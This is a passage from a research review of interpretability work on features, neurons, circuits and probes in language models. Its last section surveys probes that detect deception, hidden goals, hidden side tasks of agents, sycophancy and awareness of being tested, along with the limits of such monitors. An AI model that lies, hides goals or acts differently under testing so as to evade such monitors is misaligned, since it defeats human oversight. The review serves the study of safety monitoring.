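Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoided descriptions altogether by comparing each feature directly with the model's vocabulary. Let $E_t$ be the vector that a model puts into the stream for token $t$, and let $U_t$ be the vector that it uses at the end to calculate the score of $t$ as the next token. Each feature then has two scores for every token:

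$$\text{input score} = e_i \cdot E_t, \qquad \text{output score} = \mathrm{norm}(d_i) \cdot U_t.$$

A high input score means that the token tends to activate the feature. A high output score means that the feature makes the token more likely to come next. (The norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step.)

Liu and Deng called a feature "semantic" if its highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group. The top ten had to have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature, in Gemma 2 9B, promotes "cold", "frozen", "ice" and "refrigeration". This definition is narrow, and it probably excludes some features with clear but quite abstract meanings because no small group of tokens corresponds to them. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in code, such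 as a misspelled variable name or division by zero, in several programming languages. It did not respond to the same misspelling in English prose.

The share of semantic features changed with depth in a way that depended on the model:

| Model | Scores | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Output | High | Low | High |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Input | High | Low | High |
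| Llama 3.1 8B | Output | Near zero | Rising | Over 50% at the last layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Input | High | Negligible after the first third | Negligible |

The difference comes from the embeddings. Gemma's are tied, so it uses the same vector for a token at the input and output of the network ($E_t = U_t$). A feature in Gemma's dictionaries also usually reads and writes in similar directions. Its input and output scores are therefore nearly the same, and an early feature that recognises "ice" will look as though it also predicts "ice". Llama's embeddings are untied, so the two scores differ. Its early features recognise input tokens, and its late features promote upcoming tokens.

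The two models may be less different than the table suggests. If we count a Llama feature as semantic on either score, the share of semantic features is also high at both ends of the network and low in between. So both models probably work with tokens at the ends and with something else in the middle, and untied embeddings probably let us see that the two ends have different functions.

The exact shares don't mean much, since Liu and Deng set their thresholds from the features of one chosen layer in each model. The pattern across layers is more reliable. For output scores, it stayed much the same when they changed the thresholds, though it was less stable for input scores. A language model's judgments of the token groups, made without seeing the labels, mostly matched those labels. Liu and Deng also removed 100 semantic features per layer from the stream while the model was running. In at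 least 88% of cases, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing a non-semantic feature of similar size did.

Many of the other features may instead influence attention. In both models, features in the middle layers had the strongest potential effect on what the next attention layer attends to. In Gemma, this potential effect was stronger for features with no coherent group of tokens than for semantic ones. Llama's early layers were an exception, where features that recognise tokens could also strongly affect attention, so a feature can have both roles.

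In Llama, both kinds of semantic feature are rarest around layer 11. Transluce's ratings of neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model were also lowest there. This may be a coincidence, but neurons at that depth may score badly because few features there are tied to particular words, rather than because more features share each neuron. The flat explanation scores in Gemma suggest otherwise, so a test of both explanations would have to score features and neurons in the same layers of one model.

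The shape poses a different problem for the enumeration hypothesis. A vocabulary is equally easy to list at both ends of a network, so token neurons should be common in the last layers as well as the first. Voita and colleagues searched only the first half of OPT, so we can't tell from their counts whether the last layers have many.

### Deleting single-token features at different depths

Cho and colleagues also tested whether models use their single-token features. They selected features whose directions stood out for pointing towards one token's vector, a method that works even for dictionaries where the activation test finds almost nothing. The method selects at most 1% of the features in any layer, so its counts don't show how common such features are at each depth. The team then subtracted each selected feature from the stream wherever it was active and measured how the score of its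 token changed.

In 178 of the 208 layers tested, counting each dictionary's layers separately, the score fell significantly more than it did for randomly chosen features of similar strength. Tied embeddings account for part of this effect, because a feature that points towards a token's vector also raises that token's score. But the effect remained in eight of nine cases when the comparison features were equally well aligned with a token.

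Most of these effects are too small to call the features "necessary". With Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature lowered its token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If the other scores don't change, this reduces the odds of the token by about 2% and 23%. The effect also clearly grew with depth in Gemma 2 9B. This makes sense, because fewer layers remain to compensate when a feature is removed late in the network.

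Deleting features in early layers disrupted the layers that followed more than deleting features in late ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the total disruption was 7 to 16 times greater for features in the first quarter of the layers than for those in the last. But a layer in the first quarter has roughly eight times as many layers after it as one in the last. If the total adds up the disruption over all of them, as it seems to, this alone may explain much of the difference.

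The results also varied with the dictionary. In Llama, a token almost always returned to near its original rank after the researchers removed its feature, as if other features carried the same information. In the Gemma 2 models, this happened for only 62% to 71% of features. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the dictionaries were made, but Llama Scope and Gemma Scope also describe different models, which could contribute to the difference. Better evidence is that two dictionaries for the same Gemma models gave different effects for the same 627 tokens. A depth profile based on one dictionary may therefore not hold for another.

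Most of OPT's token detectors lower the score of the token that activates them, but single-token features usually raise their token's score, since deleting one usually lowers it. Both can be true because a neuron changes the stream, while a feature describes what the stream contains. The stream can contain "weather" while a neuron is removing it. Counting single-token features by depth can therefore show how long token information lasts, but not which layers have neurons for it.

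### Splitting and absorption

One feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. With 4,096 features there were three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco became two in a dictionary of 4 million features and eleven in the largest dictionary.

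A layer can appear to be full of single-token features because the dictionary is too small. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every occurrence of a token such as "P", which puzzled Bricken and colleagues because a model doesn't need MLP neurons to represent such features. In larger dictionaries, these features split into features for "P" in different contexts.

Feature absorption is a related fault caused by the same penalty that led to C rather than A and B. Suppose a layer has one direction for words that begin with "s" and an orthogonal direction for the word "short". On "short", both are present at strength 1, so representing them correctly with two features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature along their sum reconstructs the activations equally well with a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Training therefore tends to make the "short"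 feature absorb the general one. The feature for words that begin with "s" then doesn't activate on "short", although the network still represents that property there. Someone testing the general feature would find unexplained gaps and might wrongly conclude that the layer represents only the specific word.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common. The overlap was higher for autoencoders that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for those that keep only the $k$ strongest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but not a complete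 list of what the model uses.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that the true features come in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. On that view, a feature for base64 is a coarse description rather than an error. They also found that most features in their dictionary had a similar feature in a second model trained from a different starting point, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So dictionaries can find real structure even if they divide it up somewhat arbitrarily. This supports using them to study particular features, but not to count features.

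### Can a dictionary count a layer's features?

To test the enumeration hypothesis directly, we would need at least a rough count of the features at each depth. The obvious method is to enlarge the dictionary until the number of features in use stops growing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this number rose from about 1.0 million in the smallest dictionary to 2.7 million in the next and 12 million in the largest, with no sign of a limit. The rest of the features in each dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

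Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary with $N$ features in use was more likely than not to have one for a concept that appeared at least about once in every $N$ tokens. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion features to find one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The number of features found depends mainly on the size of the dictionary and how often concepts appear in the text. A model could still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, such as New York City, by combining "large city that isn't a capital" with "in New York State".

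The overlap between dictionaries gives another way to estimate the total number of features. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a sample, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second sample. Similarly, if two dictionaries of 131,000 features were random samples from one fixed list and shared 30% of their features, the list would have 131,000 / 0.3, or about 440,000 features. But dictionaries aren't random samples. They all tend to find the common features, which makes this estimate too low, and they can split the same feature in different ways, which makes it too high, and we can't tell which error is larger.

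Testing the hypothesis mainly requires finding out which layers have more features, which would be easier than counting the features in any one layer. Researchers could train dictionaries of several sizes on the neurons of every MLP layer in one model, with the same data and the same number of active features per token. If early layers have fewer features, their reconstruction error should stop improving at a smaller dictionary size. Repeating the measurements on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the text and the architecture. None of the studies described here did this, and most of them used the residual stream, where features from earlier layers accumulate. We therefore don't yet know, even roughly, how the number of features changes with depth.

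## Ablating and steering neurons at different depths

Researchers who use ratings and probes mostly judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it. But a neuron also writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, and in layers near the output this vector is often easier to interpret than the inputs. Researchers can test an interpretation by ablating the neuron or steering it, which means scaling its activation up or down while the model runs.

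### Neurons defined by what they write

A neuron with activation $a_i$ adds $a_i v_i$ to the stream. If $U_t$ is the vector that the model uses at the end to score token $t$, the neuron changes that token's score by roughly

$$a_i\,(U_t \cdot v_i).$$

Calculating $U_t \cdot v_i$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses, without running the model on any text. The calculation ignores the final rescaling of the stream and the effects of later layers, so it works best for neurons in the last few layers.

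In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied it to every neuron in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. They found three types of neuron with clear effects. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and hardly affect the rest. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons split the whole vocabulary, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering those of tokens that don't.

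Prediction neurons became common about halfway through the network and increased with depth, until suppression neurons abruptly became more common than them at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It also fits the last two of Lad and colleagues' four stages, in which the model first builds a prediction and then sharpens it.

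Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token did belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors together give a better estimate than any single one. If so, the strongest inputs for a neuron that suppresses years might include "founded in", "the summer of" and a bracket after someone's name, which have little in common except that a year could come next. A property of the coming output is also a feature, so this neuron could be monosemantic even if no description of the preceding text fits it.

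Some neurons act on attention instead. Attention heads often put all their attention on the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, a head that does this has very little effect on the residual stream, so it is effectively switched off. One neuron in the fifth layer makes a head in the next layer attend more to the first token. When the team removed the neuron's contribution to that head, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew. Examining the neuron's inputs or the tokens it promotes would not reveal this function.

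### Neurons that reappear in every training run

The team also looked for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly rotating the other model's layer from this correlation, and called the neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

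Only 1,253 of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met the test for universality. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons typically had negative incoming values with occasional large positive ones, as we would expect if they respond to one rare thing. Other neurons' incoming values roughly followed a bell curve.

The types of universal neuron changed with depth. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, universal neurons for single tokens were mostly in the first two layers, and those for the previous token were most common in the fifth to seventh. In late layers, almost all universal neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

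The early token neurons fit the enumeration hypothesis, but those for letters fit it imperfectly. The alphabet is very easy to enumerate, yet only 18 of the 26 letters had a universal neuron, and some letters had several near-duplicates. The test may have missed some letters, but a shortage of neurons can't easily explain why one letter has several and another has none. The near-duplicates may not be true duplicates, since few had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they could share one common feature and differ in rarer ones, which would make them polysemantic.

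In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-2 Small depends on its universal neurons by setting them to zero. Fewer than 6% of neurons were universal, but zeroing them all changed the model's predictions substantially. When the team zeroed them one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect, although this may be because it contains more of them.

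Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. If so, GPT-2 Small would work almost as well without 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. Their result for the first layer is more credible, because Lad and colleagues also found that removing that layer severely damages the model.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

One neuron in GPT-2 Medium's last layer had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. This is strange because training penalises large weights, and a neuron in the last MLP layer can only affect the output. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons like this one affect predictions.

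Before the model scores tokens, it divides the stream by its overall size $s$, so the score of token $t$ is roughly $U_t \cdot h / s$. An entropy neuron writes a vector $v_i$ for which $U_t \cdot v_i$ is close to zero for every token. This leaves the numerator almost unchanged but increases $s$, which shrinks all the scores together. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 4, which gives probabilities of 98% and 2%. If the neuron doubles $s$, the difference falls to 2 and the probabilities become 88% and 12%, so the model is less confident but still ranks the tokens in the same order.

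To test this explanation, the team fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how the loss changed, first with $s$ free to change and then with $s$ held constant. Holding $s$ constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. These six neurons wrote almost entirely to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which have almost no direct effect on the model's final scores.

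Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which models tend to fall back on when they are uncertain.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. It was especially important in repeated text. The team gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, which made the second half easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its first-half average, the model's uncertainty in the second half fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activation depended on attention heads in the sixth and seventh layers that detect repetition. When the team disabled three of these heads,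 the activation fell almost to its level before the repetition began.

Entropy neurons also exist in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B. An appendix to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes their effect as weaker in Pythia and Gemma.

These neurons add to the evidence that methods based only on inputs underrate some late neurons. An entropy neuron may respond to repeated names, copied code and any other text where the model is likely to be overconfident, and a rater who saw only those passages could reasonably call it polysemantic. This may partly explain why explanation scores fell with depth in GPT-2 XL. But nobody has shown how many low-scoring late neurons have a clear effect on the output. The searches described here selected neurons for having such an effect, so they don't show how common these neurons are.

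### Neurons that strengthen or remove what they read

Comparing a neuron's reading weights with the vector it writes gives a rough description of its function at any depth. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze did this for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. A gated neuron has two sets of reading weights, and its activation is

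$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the rescaled stream (Gemma uses GeLU instead of Swish). The study measured the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector $v$. If it is near 1, the neuron generally adds more of what it reads. If it is near −1, the neuron generally removes what it reads.

In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, with a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. The share reached half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. Most of these neurons strengthened what $w_{\text{in}}$ read, but only when the gate detected something in a separate direction.

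Because the match was rarely close to exact, many of these neurons probably add something related to what they read. For example, a neuron that reads "Ireland" might write "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle neurons enrich what the model represents about a subject, while late ones remove information that the next prediction doesn't need. They hadn't yet tested this by ablation.

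One late neuron in OLMo-7B has a clear output but confusing inputs. Its output vector concerns the word "again". Its strongest positive activations are often on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it lowers the score of "again". Its strongest negative activations have no obvious connection with the word. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that, because the residual stream has more features than dimensions, unrelated features sometimes push it away from "again" by accident, and the neuron corrects this. If they are right, the neuron has one function, and its inputs vary because of interference elsewhere in the stream. However, they chose this neuron because its output was easy to interpret, so it may not be typical.

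The pattern also differs between architectures. In GPT-2, which has no gates, neurons that remove what they read are mostly in the earlier layers. OPT also has early token detectors that push the residual stream away from the current token. In the 12 gated models, removal tends to happen in the last layers instead. What neurons do at a given depth in an older model is therefore a poor guide to what they do at the same depth in a newer one.

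### A German neuron and the phrases it unlocks

A neuron's effect can also depend on neurons in later layers. The German neuron that Quirke and colleagues studied is in the fourth of Pythia 70M's six layers. To separate its direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers, they ran the model normally and saved the activations of every later layer. They then ran it again with the German neuron fixed at its average for English text and the later layers held at their saved values, so any change in the output was the neuron's direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later layers the activations they would have had with the neuron fixed at its English average.

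The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. It directly raised the scores of common German tokens and hardly affected common English ones. It also enabled later neurons to recognise the start of a common German phrase and predict the next token. To check that the later neurons responded to the phrase and not to the wider passage, the team placed each phrase after 20 randomly chosen common German tokens.

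The team chose phrases for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one, so the results show that the mechanism exists but not how much German text depends on it. Still, they make it harder to classify layers one at a time, because a feature with its own neuron at one depth controls when the model uses shared neurons at another.

### Tracing a task through neurons

Arora and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the view that neurons are poor units of analysis. They looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject, so that the model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They called such a set a circuit and measured it in two ways.

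Let $m$ be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, the team fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every neuron at its average. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 5 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 4.5, faithfulness is 0.9. The second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit at its average and leaves everything else alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

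About 200 neurons came close to both. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons, so even a five-word sentence has over two million to choose from. The team tested the circuits on examples they hadn't used to find them and averaged the result over four kinds of sentence.

Much of the improvement over earlier work came from measuring neuron activations before the MLP layer's "down-projection", which turns them back into a vector the width of the residual stream. Several earlier studies had compared SAE features with the layer's output, after this step. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. We would expect this if features tend to align with neurons, which are a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates. The difference was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

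Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features by choosing neurons with a method called RelP, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits of the same quality. The usual method estimates a neuron's importance by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. RelP instead treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed on a given input and needs only one backward pass. The researchers used this simplified model only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

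The important neurons were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the important output coordinates were mostly in the last two. In sentences like the one about secretaries, the top neurons at the subject and the following preposition were in layers 12 to 25 (numbered 0 to 31) and mostly concerned whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, the five most important neurons were in the last three layers and mostly concerned the verb's form.

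### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 important neurons, picked 23 whose automated descriptions from Transluce were especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups. They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

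| Group | Layers of its neurons | Effect of steering on the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 | Changed |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | No change |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | Changed |
| Texas | 6, 21 | Changed to the capital of another state when suppressed |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23, 23 | Changed |
| Say Austin | 30, 31, 31 | Changed |

The changes matched what the team expected from each group's supposed function, except for the "state" group, even though the team could choose any multiplier in the range for each group. Perhaps the model doesn't need the idea of a state once it has "capital" and "Texas", or perhaps other neurons also represent it. A meaningful description and a high importance score were not enough to predict that steering would change the answer.

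The strongest result concerns one neuron in layer 23. Its automated description refers to the word "is" in text about state capitals, but the neuron makes the model name a capital. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, scaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that one neuron can control a step in the model's reasoning.

### What a small circuit can't show

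A small circuit means that few neurons matter for a task, but each of those neurons could still have many meanings. In Pythia, for example, three neurons were enough to identify the phrase "social security", so a circuit for it could be tiny, yet each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases.

The method would rarely reveal these other meanings. The agreement task uses short sentences built from a few templates. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and chemistry would look like a plural neuron because none of the sentences is about chemistry. Sparse probes have the same weakness when their negative examples are too similar.

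Some neurons in the agreement circuit seem to have more than one meaning. According to its description, one in layer 19 activates positively on chemical production and negatively on French words such as "pourrait". Another, in layer 30, activates positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Because these neurons are gated, each sign might have a single meaning, but the whole neuron has at least two. Other neurons look cleaner, such as one in layer 17 that activates positively on plural nouns in several languages.

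The team also had to exclude 12 neurons, in layers 2 to 23, that appeared in the circuits for every dataset. These neurons are always active and seem to carry no task-specific information. They are the clearest examples of neurons that are important but have no recognisable meaning.

The size of the circuits limits how widely features can be spread over neurons, at least for this task. At least 27 neurons contributed to the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found in a small model. If the features needed for agreement were spread that widely, with little overlap between their sets of neurons, the neuron circuits should have been many times larger than the SAE circuits, but they were about the same size. The comparison is imperfect because an SAE can split one feature into several, which would make the SAE circuits larger. It is still evidence that a few neurons carry most of the relevant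 information about grammatical number.

This makes it hard to defend the strong claim that features disappear from neurons at certain depths. Some of the evidence for it came from measuring a layer's output instead of its neurons, or from judging late neurons only by their inputs. Neurons with large, predictable effects appear from Llama's first layer to its last. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let newer models represent more features without using more neurons at once, so older models such as GPT-2 could be different.

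A weaker claim still holds, which is that neurons are harder to interpret at some depths than at others. None of the 23 neurons in the Dallas example is in layers 7 to 12, and Transluce's descriptions of Llama's neurons scored worst at around layer 11. Since the team chose those 23 based on their descriptions, the gap may mean that the descriptions are poor in those layers, not that the layers are unimportant. It could also be chance, since layers 24 to 29 have none of the 23 either. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, groups neurons and describes the groups automatically, which would make it easier to check many more questions without choosing neurons by hand.

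The tasks also tend to test features that we would expect to have their own neurons. Grammatical number matters in almost every English sentence, and getting it wrong greatly worsens a model's predictions, so the interference account predicts dedicated neurons for it in any layer that computes it. The enumeration hypothesis makes that prediction only if we count grammatical features separately from everything else in the layer. Rare facts are a harder test for both. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried to trace how Pythia recalls athletes' sports, they couldn't find a small set of neurons responsible for the recall.

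## Where safety-relevant concepts can be read

People who monitor AI systems want to know whether a model is lying, has judged a request harmful, or has noticed that it is being tested. These concepts are harder to label than grammatical number or state capitals, and a probe that seems to detect one of them may be detecting something simpler.

### The search for a falsehood neuron

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes to distinguish true factual completions from false ones, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Probes with few neurons did poorly, although the researchers had thought there might be a neuron dedicated to falsehood. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The Pythia models in the study have 2,048 to 16,384 neurons per layer, so this is between a sixteenth and a half of a layer.

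Even then, the team doubted that the probe detected falsehood. They suspected it had picked up the model's response to an unexpected word, because false completions are usually less expected than true ones. For example, "Rome" is unexpected after "The Eiffel Tower is in". A better test would include popular myths, which are false but expected, and obscure facts, which are true but unexpected.

The same study did find neurons that recognise the source of a text, such as the US Patent Office. The team called these a "minimal precursor for situational awareness", since they could help to detect whether an input comes from the training or the test distribution, though recognising a patent is very different from recognising a safety test. A text probably provides more evidence of its source than of its truth. Almost any few words of a patent look like a patent, but a false statement can look just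 like a true one, so the model has to compare it with facts it has learned.

Later studies did find individual neurons related to truth. *Truth Neurons* (2025) reports that they cluster in the middle layers, with smaller groups in later ones. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) ranks neurons by how well their activations predict whether an answer is correct. The top 0.01% were mostly in the middle and final layers of every model tested, with none in the early layers. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 0.01% would be about 46 of 458,752 neurons.

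With so many candidates, some neurons would score well by luck. On 1,000 evenly balanced questions, the best of 458,752 uninformative neurons would be right 57–58% of the time. But luck wouldn't concentrate high scores in particular layers, so the depth pattern is better evidence than the individual scores. The second study also suggests that its neurons may have no clear meaning of their own. This fits the 2023 result, since many neurons can contain some information about truth without any of them being dedicated to it.

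### Deception

Probes that use a whole layer can detect deception quite well. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell slightly in the last ones. It was at chance in 1.5B models, reached 70–80% in models above 7B and exceeded 90% in versions of those models trained to reason.

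The team then removed the direction the probe had found, trained another probe, and repeated this to count the informative directions. They found 20 in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. This may be because the models represent deception along many directions, or because deceptive arguments differ from honest ones in many small ways, such as tone or vagueness.

The best depth for probing also depends on what the model is doing. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked models to judge whether a response was deceptive and probed the residual stream just before the verdict. The best layer was three-quarters of the way through both models tested, at layer 48 of 64 in a Qwen model and 18 of 24 in the other. We would expect a later peak here than in *Caught in the Act*, because the model is about to state its verdict. These probes were tested on recognising deception, which is different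 from deceiving. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about the features for lying and power-seeking that they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, since a model can know about lying without doing it.

The strongest results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trains probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model says something it should know is false, for example because an earlier tool result contradicts it. The probes use six layers spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, so nobody has to choose a best layer. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines activations across tokens and layers.

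To monitor an agent, the team inserted a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They report AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 50% is chance. On two sets of tasks in which some agents had a hidden side task, the best probes scored 98.7% and 98.0%. The best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes scored only slightly higher, but they cost far less to run.

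Another of their experiments largely answers the objection that such probes only measure surprise. Two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but one had acquired that goal in training. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the honest answer, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe could still be responding to how familiar the goal is to each model, but this seems less likely because the team had trained the probe mainly on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone.

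At one threshold, this probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the probe's alarms would be correct. So a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still need a second check when the behaviour is rare.

### Refusal and sycophancy

What a probe for refusal learns depends largely on how researchers label the examples. *NeST* (2026) trains a linear probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and selects the neurons whose weights are unusually large for their layer. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) points out that a probe trained this way may learn content, such as weapons, instead of whatever makes the model refuse. It therefore labels each prompt by the model's response, keeping harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

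This doesn't fully solve the problem, because every prompt in the first group is still harmful and every prompt in the second is harmless. Comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with similar ones that it answered would be more informative. The study also tests the selected neurons causally, which can show whether they contribute to refusal. The depth at which refusal is easiest to read is much less clear than it is for deception.

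Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is one persona trait. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studied it in Gemma 2 2B and 9B with probes that combined several layers. Templeton and colleagues found SAE features for sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that changing such features altered what the model wrote, but they looked only at the middle of the model.

### Awareness of being tested

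Researchers have looked for test awareness at every depth in dozens of models, and their results differ. They usually take pairs of prompts or answers, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and average the residual stream over each kind. The difference between the two averages is the probe's direction.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) applied this method to Llama 3.3 70B. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) extended it to 11 smaller models, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) to 35. All three papers tested their probes on the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) instead compared prompts from an honesty benchmark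 with real user prompts.

| Study | Models | Depth of best layer | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Manek | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B | 0.96 and 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Manek | Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B | 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.75 and 0.73 |
| Manek | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | 0.89, 0.98 and 0.30 | 0.76, 0.66 and 0.59 |
| Nayan and colleagues | 35 models up to 32B | Median 0.46 | Up to 0.86 |
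| Heidari and colleagues | Six models, 7B to 49B | Middle to late in five | Above 0.7 |

Manek concludes that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, and suggests that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly. The evidence for this is weak. For Gemma 2 27B, the best of 46 layers reached an AUROC of 0.59 on 400 questions, where chance alone produces a standard error of about 0.03. This is barely a signal, so the depth of that layer is little evidence of a trend.

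The result for Qwen 2.5 14B has a different problem because it comes from the first of the model's 48 layers (a depth of 0.021). Manek recorded the stream as it enters each layer, before attention, so at the first layer it contains only the starting vector for each token. The probe's direction came from answer tokens such as "A" and "B", so at that depth it can reflect only the difference between the letters. The AUROC of 0.75 must come from the two sets of questions using different words, so it doesn't show that the model recognises tests.

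A probe meant to detect tests can also end up detecting benchmark formatting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used ordinary requests written like benchmark questions and tests written like casual messages. In every layer, a standard probe labelled over 94% of the benchmark-style requests as tests. A probe trained on pairs that separated format from purpose correctly distinguished tests from ordinary requests in every layer, so the training data mattered more than the depth.

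*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also suggests that a good result on one benchmark can be misleading. The study used probes to predict whether a model would emit a marker of unspoken test awareness. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four benchmarks, while four standard directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these directions scored 0.93 on one benchmark and below chance on another.

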